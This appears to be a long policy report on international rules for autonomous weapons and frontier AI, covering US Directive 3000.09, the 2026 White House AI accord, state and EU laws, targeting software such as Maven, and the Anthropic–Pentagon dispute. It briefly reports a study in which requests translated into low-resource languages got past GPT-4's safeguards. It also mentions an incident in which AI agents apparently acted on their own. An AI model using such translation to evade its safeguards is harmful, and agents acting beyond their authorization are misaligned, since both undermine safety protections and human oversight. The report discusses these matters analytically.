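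The 1996 opinion also shows the weakness of this argument. The judges agreed that humanitarian law covers nuclear weapons, but they could not decide whether a state whose survival was at stake could lawfully use them. Governments have a similar difficulty with autonomous weapons. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The US government describes this standard as flexible, and it does not require an operator to control the weapon by hand. Austria says that humans must always remain in control. A drone that chooses among the vehicles in a valley might meet the American standard but not the Austrian one. Austria warned the September meeting that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law.

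Brazil complained that the group's final report left out a prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. In Brazil's view, existing law already contains this prohibition, but it is hard to argue that all states accept a rule if they can't agree to write it down.

Opponents of a treaty are right that existing law applies, but that law is not clear enough. States could clarify it without a treaty, as seventeen of them, including the United States and China, did for private military companies in 2008. The Montreux Document sets out how existing law applies to these companies and creates no new legal duties.

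### Weapons reviews in practice

The duty to review new weapons requires governments to apply general rules to a particular weapon, such as a drone. Before the weapon is used, a government lawyer asks whether any treaty bans it, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. The lawyer can see secret test results that no government would show to foreigners. The United States has reviewed its weapons since 1974, although it never joined the protocol that contains the duty.

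The protocol has more than 170 parties, but only about twenty states are publicly known to have a standing procedure for reviewing weapons. Some of the rest may review weapons in secret, and many buy them from countries that have already reviewed them, but a buyer still has to carry out its own review.

A weapon can also pass a careful review even though other governments find it intolerable. In 1988 a legal review for the US Army concluded that the laws of war allowed the use of lasers against enemy soldiers, even though the lasers could blind them. Seven years later, states adopted a CCW protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the United States eventually joined it. The reviewer had applied the law as he understood it, and changing that law took an agreement between states.

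Autonomous weapons are harder to review than rifles because their performance depends heavily on where they are used. A small country that imports an autonomous drone may have no suitable test range and no access to the code. Reviews can catch plainly unlawful weapons, at least in states that take reviews seriously, but they can't produce a common standard.

### Directive 3000.09, step by step

The United States has one of the most detailed public policies on these weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012, nearly fourteen years before the CCW group agreed on what an autonomous weapon is, and revised it in January 2023. It bans no type of autonomous weapon. Instead it sets conditions that a weapon must meet on its way to the battlefield:

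1. Officials check whether the directive applies. It leaves out cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and mines.
2. They classify the weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects its own, and some autonomous weapons have an operator who can watch and stop them.
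3. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, three senior officials must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
4. Engineers test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator. According to the Congressional Research Service, a change in how the system operates, for example through machine learning, means testing it again.
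5. Before the armed forces field the weapon, three officials must approve it again. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research.
6. Commanders need training and written procedures for the weapon, and its controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand.

The two rounds of senior approval are in addition to the ordinary legal review. The Department of Defense says they apply to autonomous weapons that are not specifically exempt. The main exemptions are for supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones by shooting at objects such as missiles, and for weapons such as jammers that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The table applies the directive to weapons discussed earlier.

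| Weapon | How the directive treats it | Senior approval needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Outside the directive | No |
| Drone that steers into a tank its pilot has marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Phalanx gun shooting at missiles, with a sailor able to stop it | Autonomous but supervised, defending a crewed ship | No |
| Drone that searches a valley for tanks | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| Drone that hunts individual soldiers | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

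American policy differs most from the Red Cross proposal in the last row, where the Pentagon could approve a weapon that the proposal would prohibit.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". In early 2023, ten years after the directive took effect, it was unclear whether any weapon had gone through that review. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and lethal enough to need it, or the Pentagon had granted waivers. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify lawmakers of waivers and changes to the directive, and to report to them every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

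### A policy its own government can rewrite

The 2023 version of the directive appears to be still in force, but on 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum instructing the Pentagon to rewrite it (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The Pentagon had 90 days (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*), which ended in early September, but by early December it had announced no new text. Democrats in Congress fear that the rewrite will weaken safety procedures and human input (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

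Other orders point towards fewer restrictions. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The June memorandum also bars companies from disabling models the military has deployed (Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). The "any lawful use" requirement applies the argument from existing law to contracts, because it leaves the law as the only limit. Anthropic evidently did not think the law alone was enough, and refused to remove its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon retaliated in February and March with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive measures.

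A defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would make the review process a legal requirement. It would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, that the weapon record why it selected a target, and that the Pentagon keep a database of failures and near misses. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. The Senate version would have the Pentagon's operational test office check that the weapons work as expected, but this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

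A directive is easy to change, which is an advantage when the technology moves fast but also means other countries can't rely on it. A state that wants to leave the landmine treaty has to give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice runs out, it stays bound until the war ends. By contrast, a president can change the Pentagon's policy during a war, and the Pentagon then has 30 days to tell Congress.

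### Could autonomy spare civilians?

The Russian delegate told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm of war, and American diplomats have made a similar case for years. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that fails to stop, because he could be killed if he waits another second. A machine can wait, because an army can accept the risk of losing it. A guided munition can also abort its attack when it loses its target, and an accurate one can carry a smaller warhead.

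Whether this happens depends on error rates, which armies rarely publish. In the earlier example of a drone searching among 980 civilians and 20 fighters, a 2% error rate made more than half the targets civilians. To pick out no more than one civilian for every ten fighters, the drone would need an error rate below 0.2%. Drones may reach that rate for tanks, which few other things look like, long before they reach it for people in ordinary clothes.

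The argument that autonomous weapons can be precise is a reason not to ban them all, since a total ban would also forbid the most precise ones. It is a weak objection to the Red Cross proposal, which would still allow accurate weapons to be used against military objects away from civilians. A government that values precision could even welcome a treaty that required accuracy tests.

### Would a ban bind only the scrupulous?

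Opponents also say that a ban would disarm only the states that comply with it. Singapore, which shares the aim of binding rules, made a careful version of this argument at the September meeting, saying that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of developing and using these weapons stayed out. If Ukraine joined and Russia did not, Ukraine would give up drones that can seek targets without a radio link, while Russia could keep building them.

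Unscrupulous armies would ignore a ban, but they also ignore the existing laws of war, and hardly anyone concludes that careful armies should stop obeying those. The objection is stronger against a weapons ban because an army can usually spare civilians and still win, but it may lose if it gives up a weapon that its enemy has.

Negotiators have ways to reduce that disadvantage. Many states joined the 1925 protocol against poison gas on the condition that it would stop binding them if an enemy used gas first. A similar condition could suit limits on weapons used between armies, but not rules that protect civilians, which an army must follow whatever its enemy does. Negotiators can also provide that a treaty takes effect only once certain states have joined, but then it may never take effect. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty is still not in force because it requires 44 named states to ratify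 it and several never have.

The objection still holds for a country that faces a dangerous neighbour outside the treaty. It is much weaker for countries with no such enemy, and for rules on testing or record-keeping, which do little to weaken an army in battle. A government can also stop its manufacturers from exporting weapons to militias without weakening its own army.

### Why the US government wants frontier AI rules made at home

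The Trump administration has opposed international AI rules since its first months. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. That September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. A year later Vance again praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

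National rules leave room for experiments, which is a good practical reason to prefer them. Once New York's law is in force, officials can compare its 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents with California's 15-day deadline and correct the worse rule. But this way of learning depends on mistakes that governments can recover from, so it is reasonable for reporting deadlines and much less so for a rule whose failure could start an epidemic.

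Voters can also hold lawmakers accountable for national rules. A legislature can repeal an unpopular law, whereas an unpopular treaty may outlast several governments. Public opinion clearly has some effect in the United States. The White House meeting that produced the companies' safety accord in September 2026 was meant to address Americans' fears about AI, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Yet neither voters nor Congress approved the accord, and people in other countries had no say in it.

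Supporters of national rules also fear that a rival could capture a global regulator, as has happened in other bodies. Authoritarian governments have misused Interpol, the international police organisation, by asking it to circulate notices against dissidents abroad. An AI regulator with access to unreleased models would be a more tempting target, because its staff would learn secrets worth billions of dollars.

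That is a strong argument against a powerful global agency, but most arrangements under discussion would not create one. States can share incident reports or agree on common tests and let each government apply them to its own companies, as they do with aviation standards. National regulators can be captured too, usually by the industry they supervise. Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump planned to consult the industry before naming someone to oversee the companies' accord.

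### The accord of September 2026

The accord, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is the clearest test of the view that AI companies can regulate themselves. Trump signed it at the White House on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it commits the companies to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and to give oversight staff enough power to act. An independent auditor must assess whether these controls work, and a board committee at each company must review the findings.

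The White House announced no means of enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Some of the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. However, according to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, and Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure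 that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Two months from a signature to a timetable is quick by diplomatic standards, which is evidence for the argument about speed. But so far the companies have mostly promised to set up procedures, and they have not agreed on a result that would stop them from releasing a model.

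The independence of the auditors is another weak point. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but the question is fair. Auditors have a reason to be lenient with a company that chooses and pays them, and nobody inspects the work of the accord's auditors. Companies listed on American stock exchanges also pay their own financial auditors, but in 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress created a public board to inspect those auditors' work.

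Internal controls can fail when a company is in a hurry. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models for months before the Hugging Face incident. Yet OpenAI voluntarily halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. Companies do sometimes restrain themselves, but outsiders can't tell in advance when they will.

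Courts may fill some of the gap with existing law. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face incident under a state law against computer fraud, and the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying the AI agents acted on their own. Anthropic has told potential investors that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The prospect of damages gives a company a reason to be careful, whatever it has promised. But courts act after the harm is done, and no company could pay for the worst disasters that supporters of international rules worry about.

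### What state and European laws reach

Congress is at an impasse over AI legislation, which Trump continues to oppose, so the binding American rules come from the states. Most state laws cover narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions, but three apply to frontier developers. The table compares these three with the European Union's AI Act.

| Law | Main duties of large frontier developers | Start |
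|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | January 2027 |
| EU, AI Act | Evaluate models with systemic risk, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, report serious incidents | August 2025 |

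These laws have effects beyond the places that passed them. Most leading American developers are headquartered in California and all of them do business there, so the state's law works almost like a national one. The European law applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the model was trained, and the European Commission can fine offenders up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Illinois will require audits, which the accord does not.

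None of the four requires a developer to get a licence before it trains or releases a model. They rely mostly on companies to assess their own risks and report them truthfully. The European act excludes military uses and applies mainly once a model is on the European market, so a model that an American company uses only in its own research may fall outside it. California's law goes a little further and requires the largest developers to summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they see in internal use.

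National law largely cannot reach a foreign developer that stays out of the country's market. When Italy's data protection authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. This achieved the aim of privacy law, because the data no longer went to China. But anyone in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek's models and run them at home, so a safety law would have achieved very little.

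This argument faces a further difficulty in the United States, where the federal government has been trying to override state laws, the source of much of the experimentation that makes national rules attractive. Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and members of Congress have repeatedly tried to pre-empt them. If these efforts succeed before Congress passes its own AI rules, little besides the accord will remain in place.

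### Keeping the lead

Trump resists limits mainly because the United States is ahead of China. "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot," he said on the day of the accord. He described a race with no second place and said he "didn't want to do anything" about cooperating with China "because we're leading." The two governments had agreed the week before on a channel for handling AI incidents. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that at his summit with Xi Jinping, Trump argued for unfettered development, while Xi showed some openness to setting boundaries.

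There are serious arguments for a country trying to stay ahead in frontier AI. Frontier models help with code-breaking, cyber defence and weapons design, so the first country to have the best models can fix its own weaknesses before an enemy finds them. A democracy may also be a safer owner of such power than a dictatorship. And a country that is ahead can slow down without falling behind if a model starts to behave dangerously, unlike one that is level with its rival.

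But if the United States has a large lead, it can require several months of safety testing and still be ahead. Such rules threaten the lead only if it is small, and Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months suggests that it is fairly small. In that case, a treaty that also slowed China would be more useful to the United States. A lead also does not protect against accidents at home, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident were American.

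An agreement's effect on the American lead depends on its design. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead. If both countries stop at a fixed level of ability that the Americans have just reached, Chinese developers reach it eight months later and the lead is gone. If both countries instead work at half speed, Chinese developers need sixteen months to reach today's American level, so the lead doubles when measured in time. Protecting its lead is therefore a good reason for the United States to refuse a fixed ceiling, but not to refuse a shared speed limit that it could check. China would probably prefer the ceiling, since it would let China catch up.

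## The case that these two issues are the wrong ones to single out

Some critics agree that AI needs international rules but think diplomats have chosen the wrong subjects. Many governments of poorer countries would start with access to the technology. Other critics object that talks on autonomous weapons leave out the software that recommends targets to human commanders, which may already affect who dies in far more strikes than autonomous weapons do. Civilian AI laws also exclude armies, and the weapons talks exclude most AI, so a frontier model used by an army can fall outside both.

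### What poorer countries want first

A government with no AI developers and few data centres has little to restrain. It is more likely to ask whether its clinics can afford good models, whether the models work in its languages, and who is writing the rules. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that international initiatives have focused less on AI's possible benefits than on its dangers, perhaps because they include few policymakers from poorer countries. In 2024, a UN advisory body found that seven countries belonged to all seven of the non-UN AI initiatives it examined, while 118, mostly poorer ones, belonged to none. Only three African governments signed the Bletchley declaration. By contrast, more than 140 countries sponsored a Chinese resolution in the UN General Assembly in July 2024 on helping poorer countries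 build their AI skills and infrastructure.

Critics conclude that a safety agenda written by the countries that own the technology will not last. Those countries need other countries' help to screen DNA orders, report incidents and shut down runaway systems. A government that gains nothing from the rules has little reason to spend money enforcing them. If the countries that urge caution also restrict exports of advanced chips, such a government may decide that safety is an excuse for keeping their lead, and accept models that another supplier offers without conditions.

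The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gives this argument some support. It allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. India considered the treaty discriminatory, refused to join, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. But nearly every other country did join, partly because the treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology, so an unequal agreement can last if the weaker parties get something in return.

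Access and safety also overlap more than the quarrel suggests. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated dangerous requests into languages with little online text, such as Zulu, and got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time when they could try several languages. The same requests in English almost always failed. Developers have improved their safeguards since then, but the experiment shows that a safety test designed only for English speakers can miss a danger to everyone. Sharing computing power is harder to reconcile with safety, because more large data centres mean more places where someone could train a dangerous model. But a clinic running a finished model needs far less computing power than a laboratory training a new one, so richer countries could help others run models without spreading the capacity to train them.

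The complaint about ownership applies much less to autonomous weapons. Pakistan called for a ban in 2013, and in 2023 more than thirty Latin American and Caribbean states called for binding rules. Most of the resistance to such measures comes from countries that can build the weapons.

Other critics would add disinformation, surveillance and labour to the list. Under the four factors used earlier to judge whether a problem needs international rules, each has a part that crosses borders:

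- **Disinformation** travels easily, but governments disagree about what it is. Carnegie notes that China's rules against "fake and harmful information" from chatbots extend to content about subverting state power. A treaty in similar words would be useful to censors.
- **Surveillance** mostly harms the residents of the state that does the watching, and that state's government would have to sign the treaty. The international part is the trade in equipment. Steven Feldstein, a Carnegie researcher, counted at least 75 countries using AI surveillance in 2019, and Huawei alone supplied at least 50.
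- **Labour** is largely a national matter when AI replaces workers, but the work of preparing training data moves between countries. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI. If Kenya demanded higher pay, the contractor could hire elsewhere.

The main reply to all of these objections is that a short list makes agreement possible. When states negotiate ten subjects together, a government that dislikes one of them can hold up the other nine. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer began in 1987 with limits on eight chemicals, and its members have since extended it to nearly a hundred. Yet China and India stayed out until richer countries agreed in 1990 to pay for a fund to help poorer ones switch to substitutes. The protocol is therefore a good precedent for starting with a few restrictions, as long as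 reluctant states are offered something in exchange.

A short list doesn't have to contain these two items, though. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, also favours narrow subjects, but he expects the UN to achieve more on civilian ones because the major military powers disagree sharply about weapons. In September 2026, after he wrote, the CCW group agreed on its characterization of autonomous weapons. That weakens his point somewhat, but the states have still not agreed on any limits.

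### Software that recommends targets

Suppose a program searches phone records, marks a man as a probable militant and gives his address. An officer approves a strike, and a pilot bombs the house. No autonomous weapon was involved, because people approved the strike and carried it out. But the officer would never have considered this man if the program had not flagged him.

The most detailed account of such a system comes from Gaza. In 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews in *+972 Magazine* with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They described a program called Lavender, which scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group and at its peak marked 37,000 of them. One officer said he spent about twenty seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man. A sample check had found that the program was right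 about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their figures. Still, several people with direct experience gave broadly consistent accounts, which is better evidence than we have for most claims about autonomous weapons.

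More is public about the American equivalent, the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. Image-recognition software marks possible targets with yellow boxes in live video from drones and satellites, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The user picks a target, compares the distance, fuel and time for each aircraft or missile that could reach it, and orders the strike on the same screen. Language models let analysts question the system in plain English and ask it for possible courses of action. The Decoder cites a *Guardian* report that the system also recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike.

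CSIS credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. That was ten times what they could have managed before. By 9 April the total had passed 13,000, according to US Central Command figures cited by Vision of Humanity. In earlier exercises, about 20 people using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people each worked twelve hours on 1,000 targets, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time. Nobody outside the military knows how many people checked the targets in Iran, and planners usually prepare many of the targets for an opening attack long beforehand.

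The evidence is therefore good on speed and poor on accuracy. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of judgement, but it gives no error rates, and some of its information came from Palantir. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, is more cautious and describes the degree of human oversight in Iran as unclear. It attributes an American strike, which killed nearly 200 civilians at a school in Minab, to out-of-date or otherwise faulty data that people had failed to check, though it says AI tools almost certainly played some part in preparing the strike. It blames the people involved, not the software, so a ban on autonomous weapons would have made no difference.

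Defenders of the present definition can answer that the law already covers these cases. The officer who approves a strike must do everything feasible to verify the target, whoever or whatever suggested it. Defenders can also argue that it would be hard to say which software counts. Maps, weather forecasts and spreadsheets help to choose targets, and a treaty covering all of them would lose the support of the armies that rely on them most.

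That is a good reason to keep targeting software out of the definition of a weapon, but not to leave it without rules. Governments could agree on standards for the human approval, such as recording what the officer saw and how long the check took, and regularly measuring the program's errors. Armies would lose less by meeting these standards than by giving up the software, and the standards would apply to far more strikes than rules on weapons that few armies yet use.

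### Nuclear warning and advice

Nuclear command and control has the same gap. Neither a missile that flies to coordinates chosen by people nor a computer that warns of an attack is an autonomous weapon. But a leader warned of incoming missiles may have only minutes to respond, and the warning largely determines the decision.

On 9 November 1979, computers at the American air-defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Fighter jets took off before officers checked satellites and radars and found that no missiles were coming. No machine had authority to launch anything. An AI system that combined data from many sensors might have spotted the mistake sooner. It might also have made the false attack look more convincing, and the officers would have had more trouble checking it if the same system had processed all their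 other data.

Political promises so far concern the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that people should control that decision, but they left open how much AI could shape the warning and advice a president receives. Critics have a strong case for adding AI's role in warning and advice to the agenda, because one error could kill more people than any autonomous weapon in use today. But a forum of 128 states is a bad place to discuss it, because no nuclear power will describe its warning system to so many others, and the nine nuclear states can discuss false alarms among themselves.

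### What civilian AI laws leave out

Governments have written most of their AI rules for civilian uses. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private company. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still covers the civilian use of a system sold to both hospitals and armies. The exclusion also stops applying if an army later hands a military system to the police.

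The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024, was the first binding treaty on AI. Under Article 3, "matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention". Governments also don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. California's SB 53 has a less noticeable exclusion in its definition of catastrophic risk, which leaves out the lawful activity of the federal government.

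| Text | What it leaves out | What it can still cover |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes | The same technology in civilian or police use |
| Council of Europe convention | National defence, and national security if a government so chooses | Other uses by public authorities, such as welfare or policing |
| California's SB 53 | Risks from lawful federal activity | Risks from the same model in other hands |
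| CCW characterization of autonomous weapons | Civilian AI, and military software that only recommends targets | A frontier model that selects and engages targets as part of a weapon |

These exclusions have practical reasons. Under the EU's treaties, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state, so the EU could hardly have regulated it. Many governments would probably have refused to join the Council of Europe's convention if it had given human rights monitors a say over their armies. Even without AI legislation, humanitarian law applies to armies, and most states have a duty to review new weapons.

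The weakness of this reply is that humanitarian law and civilian AI law cover different things. A weapons reviewer checks whether soldiers can use a particular weapon lawfully, while frontier AI laws deal with whether a developer has tested its model for dangerous behaviour and protected it from theft. When an army uses a frontier model, someone should make both kinds of check, but few governments require it.

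### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 this gap led to a public fight between Anthropic and the U.S. government. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the basic facts, which are undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won an agreement with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. Its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical means to enforce the limits.

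In autumn 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but gave it three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use emergency powers to compel it to supply the model without restrictions. Anthropic refused. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk.

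The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also denied any wish to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", as quoted by WFMD. The dispute was mainly over who decides which military uses are allowed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, sides with the government, arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a vital system. Voters can also remove a president but not the head of an AI company. In Anthropic's favour, a developer knows its model's failures better than most customers do, and a company can normally decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe.

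Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had used two different laws, and the results conflict:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. She set aside one of the two designations and blocked Trump's order. The government's appeal was still pending in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.
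- In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge did not think that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was the kind of risk the law meant.

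On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. For now, only one of the two designations stands.

Both courts dealt with procurement law, free speech and fair procedure. Neither had to decide whether a frontier model is reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and it is hard to find a body that does. The CCW group discusses weapons but has not agreed on any test for the models inside them. Frontier AI laws mostly do not cover military use. The remaining limit was a clause in one company's contract, and the Pentagon can avoid it by using another supplier. CSIS reports that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide their technology on classified networks.

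The military was meanwhile using Claude to help plan strikes in Iran. Claude provided the language-model functions in Maven, and Responsible Statecraft reported that the military would keep using Claude until it found a replacement. As far as is publicly known, this broke neither of Anthropic's two limits, because people approved the strikes. Anthropic risked billions of dollars in revenue to restrict military AI, but even it permitted targeting support, as the diplomats do.

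A weapons treaty could close part of the gap. The Red Cross proposal would probably ban a weapon that let today's language models pick its targets, because it would be too unpredictable. But no treaty now under negotiation would cover the use of Claude in Maven.

### One institution or many

Some people would fill such gaps by putting all of AI under one international body. In spring 2023, three of OpenAI's founders proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported the idea. Cihon, Maas and Kemp had already looked at how central institutions fared in other fields in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020).

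They found that a central body can be powerful. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking World Trade Organization rules. A small country with three diplomats to spare can also take part more easily in one body than in ten, which partly answers the complaint that poorer states have no voice.

But central bodies are slow to set up. In 1947 it took 19 countries eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, it took 125 parties 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. A single body also gives lobbyists a single target, although powerful states and companies can dominate a scattered system too, because they can afford to send people to every meeting. If the central body fails, it may discredit better proposals that come later.

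Cihon and colleagues also describe a choice between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement limited its legal duties so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, and the United States later left anyway. An AI body that included every state and every subject would face the same pressure. Cihon and colleagues think a well-designed central body with a manageable set of subjects could work well, but they warn that locking in a bad design may be worse than fragmentation.

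Nabil opposes a single agency more firmly. He argues that autonomous weapons, surveillance and economic development need different expertise, and that the nuclear comparison is misleading because nuclear technology is physical, mostly in state hands and plainly dangerous to everyone. The contrast is weaker for frontier AI than for AI in general, because training a frontier model takes huge physical data centres that are hard to hide. But he is right that governments disagree much more about the dangers of AI than about those of nuclear proliferation.

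Carnegie expects a patchwork of overlapping institutions for science, standards, security and the sharing of benefits, each of which could have the members its subject needs. The drawbacks are duplication, gaps, and "forum shopping", in which a government takes a question to whichever body is likely to give the answer it wants. Specialised bodies can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and its members did not agree to phase these down until 2016.

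Separate institutions still suit frontier AI and autonomous weapons better than a single one, because the two issues need different countries to take part. In a joint negotiation, a government that opposed limits on its drones could also block an agreement to report AI incidents. Targeting software would need separate arrangements. Cihon and colleagues mention a proposal to divide military AI into several treaties, on testing, responsibility and limits on use, so that major powers could join at least some of them. A treaty on testing could apply to any AI that helps select targets, without negotiators first having to agree that the software is a weapon.

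## What talks on autonomous weapons have produced

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in the CCW since 2014, longer than they have negotiated over any other danger from AI. The talks are therefore a fair test of the claim that large UN forums can produce rules for AI. By December 2026 the parties had agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, a list of precautions for using them, and a plan to draft an instrument by 2028. They had not agreed to ban or limit any weapon that existing law allows.

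### How the CCW works

States adopted the convention in 1980 as a framework to which they could add protocols, each covering one kind of weapon. The five protocols now cover fragments that X-rays can't detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state must accept at least two protocols when it joins, and the others bind it only if it accepts them. In May 2026 the laser protocol had 111 parties out of a possible 128, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

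Binding rules on autonomous weapons would most likely take the form of a sixth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. By long practice, the parties need consensus both to open negotiations and to adopt the result. A government that dislikes a protocol could decline to join it, but still has a reason to block it. Once most states have adopted a rule, journalists, courts and allied governments start to judge every country's weapons by it, including those of countries that stayed out. An ally may then refuse to buy a weapon that breaks the rule or to let it cross its territory.

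Consensus gives every party a veto, but the veto is more useful to governments that are content with existing law. If talks fail, the law stays as it is, so these governments lose nothing by objecting. Governments that want new rules can use the veto only to stop weak ones. About fifty states did so in 2011, when the United States, Russia and China were ready to accept a protocol restricting older cluster munitions. The fifty rejected it because most of them had already joined a complete ban.

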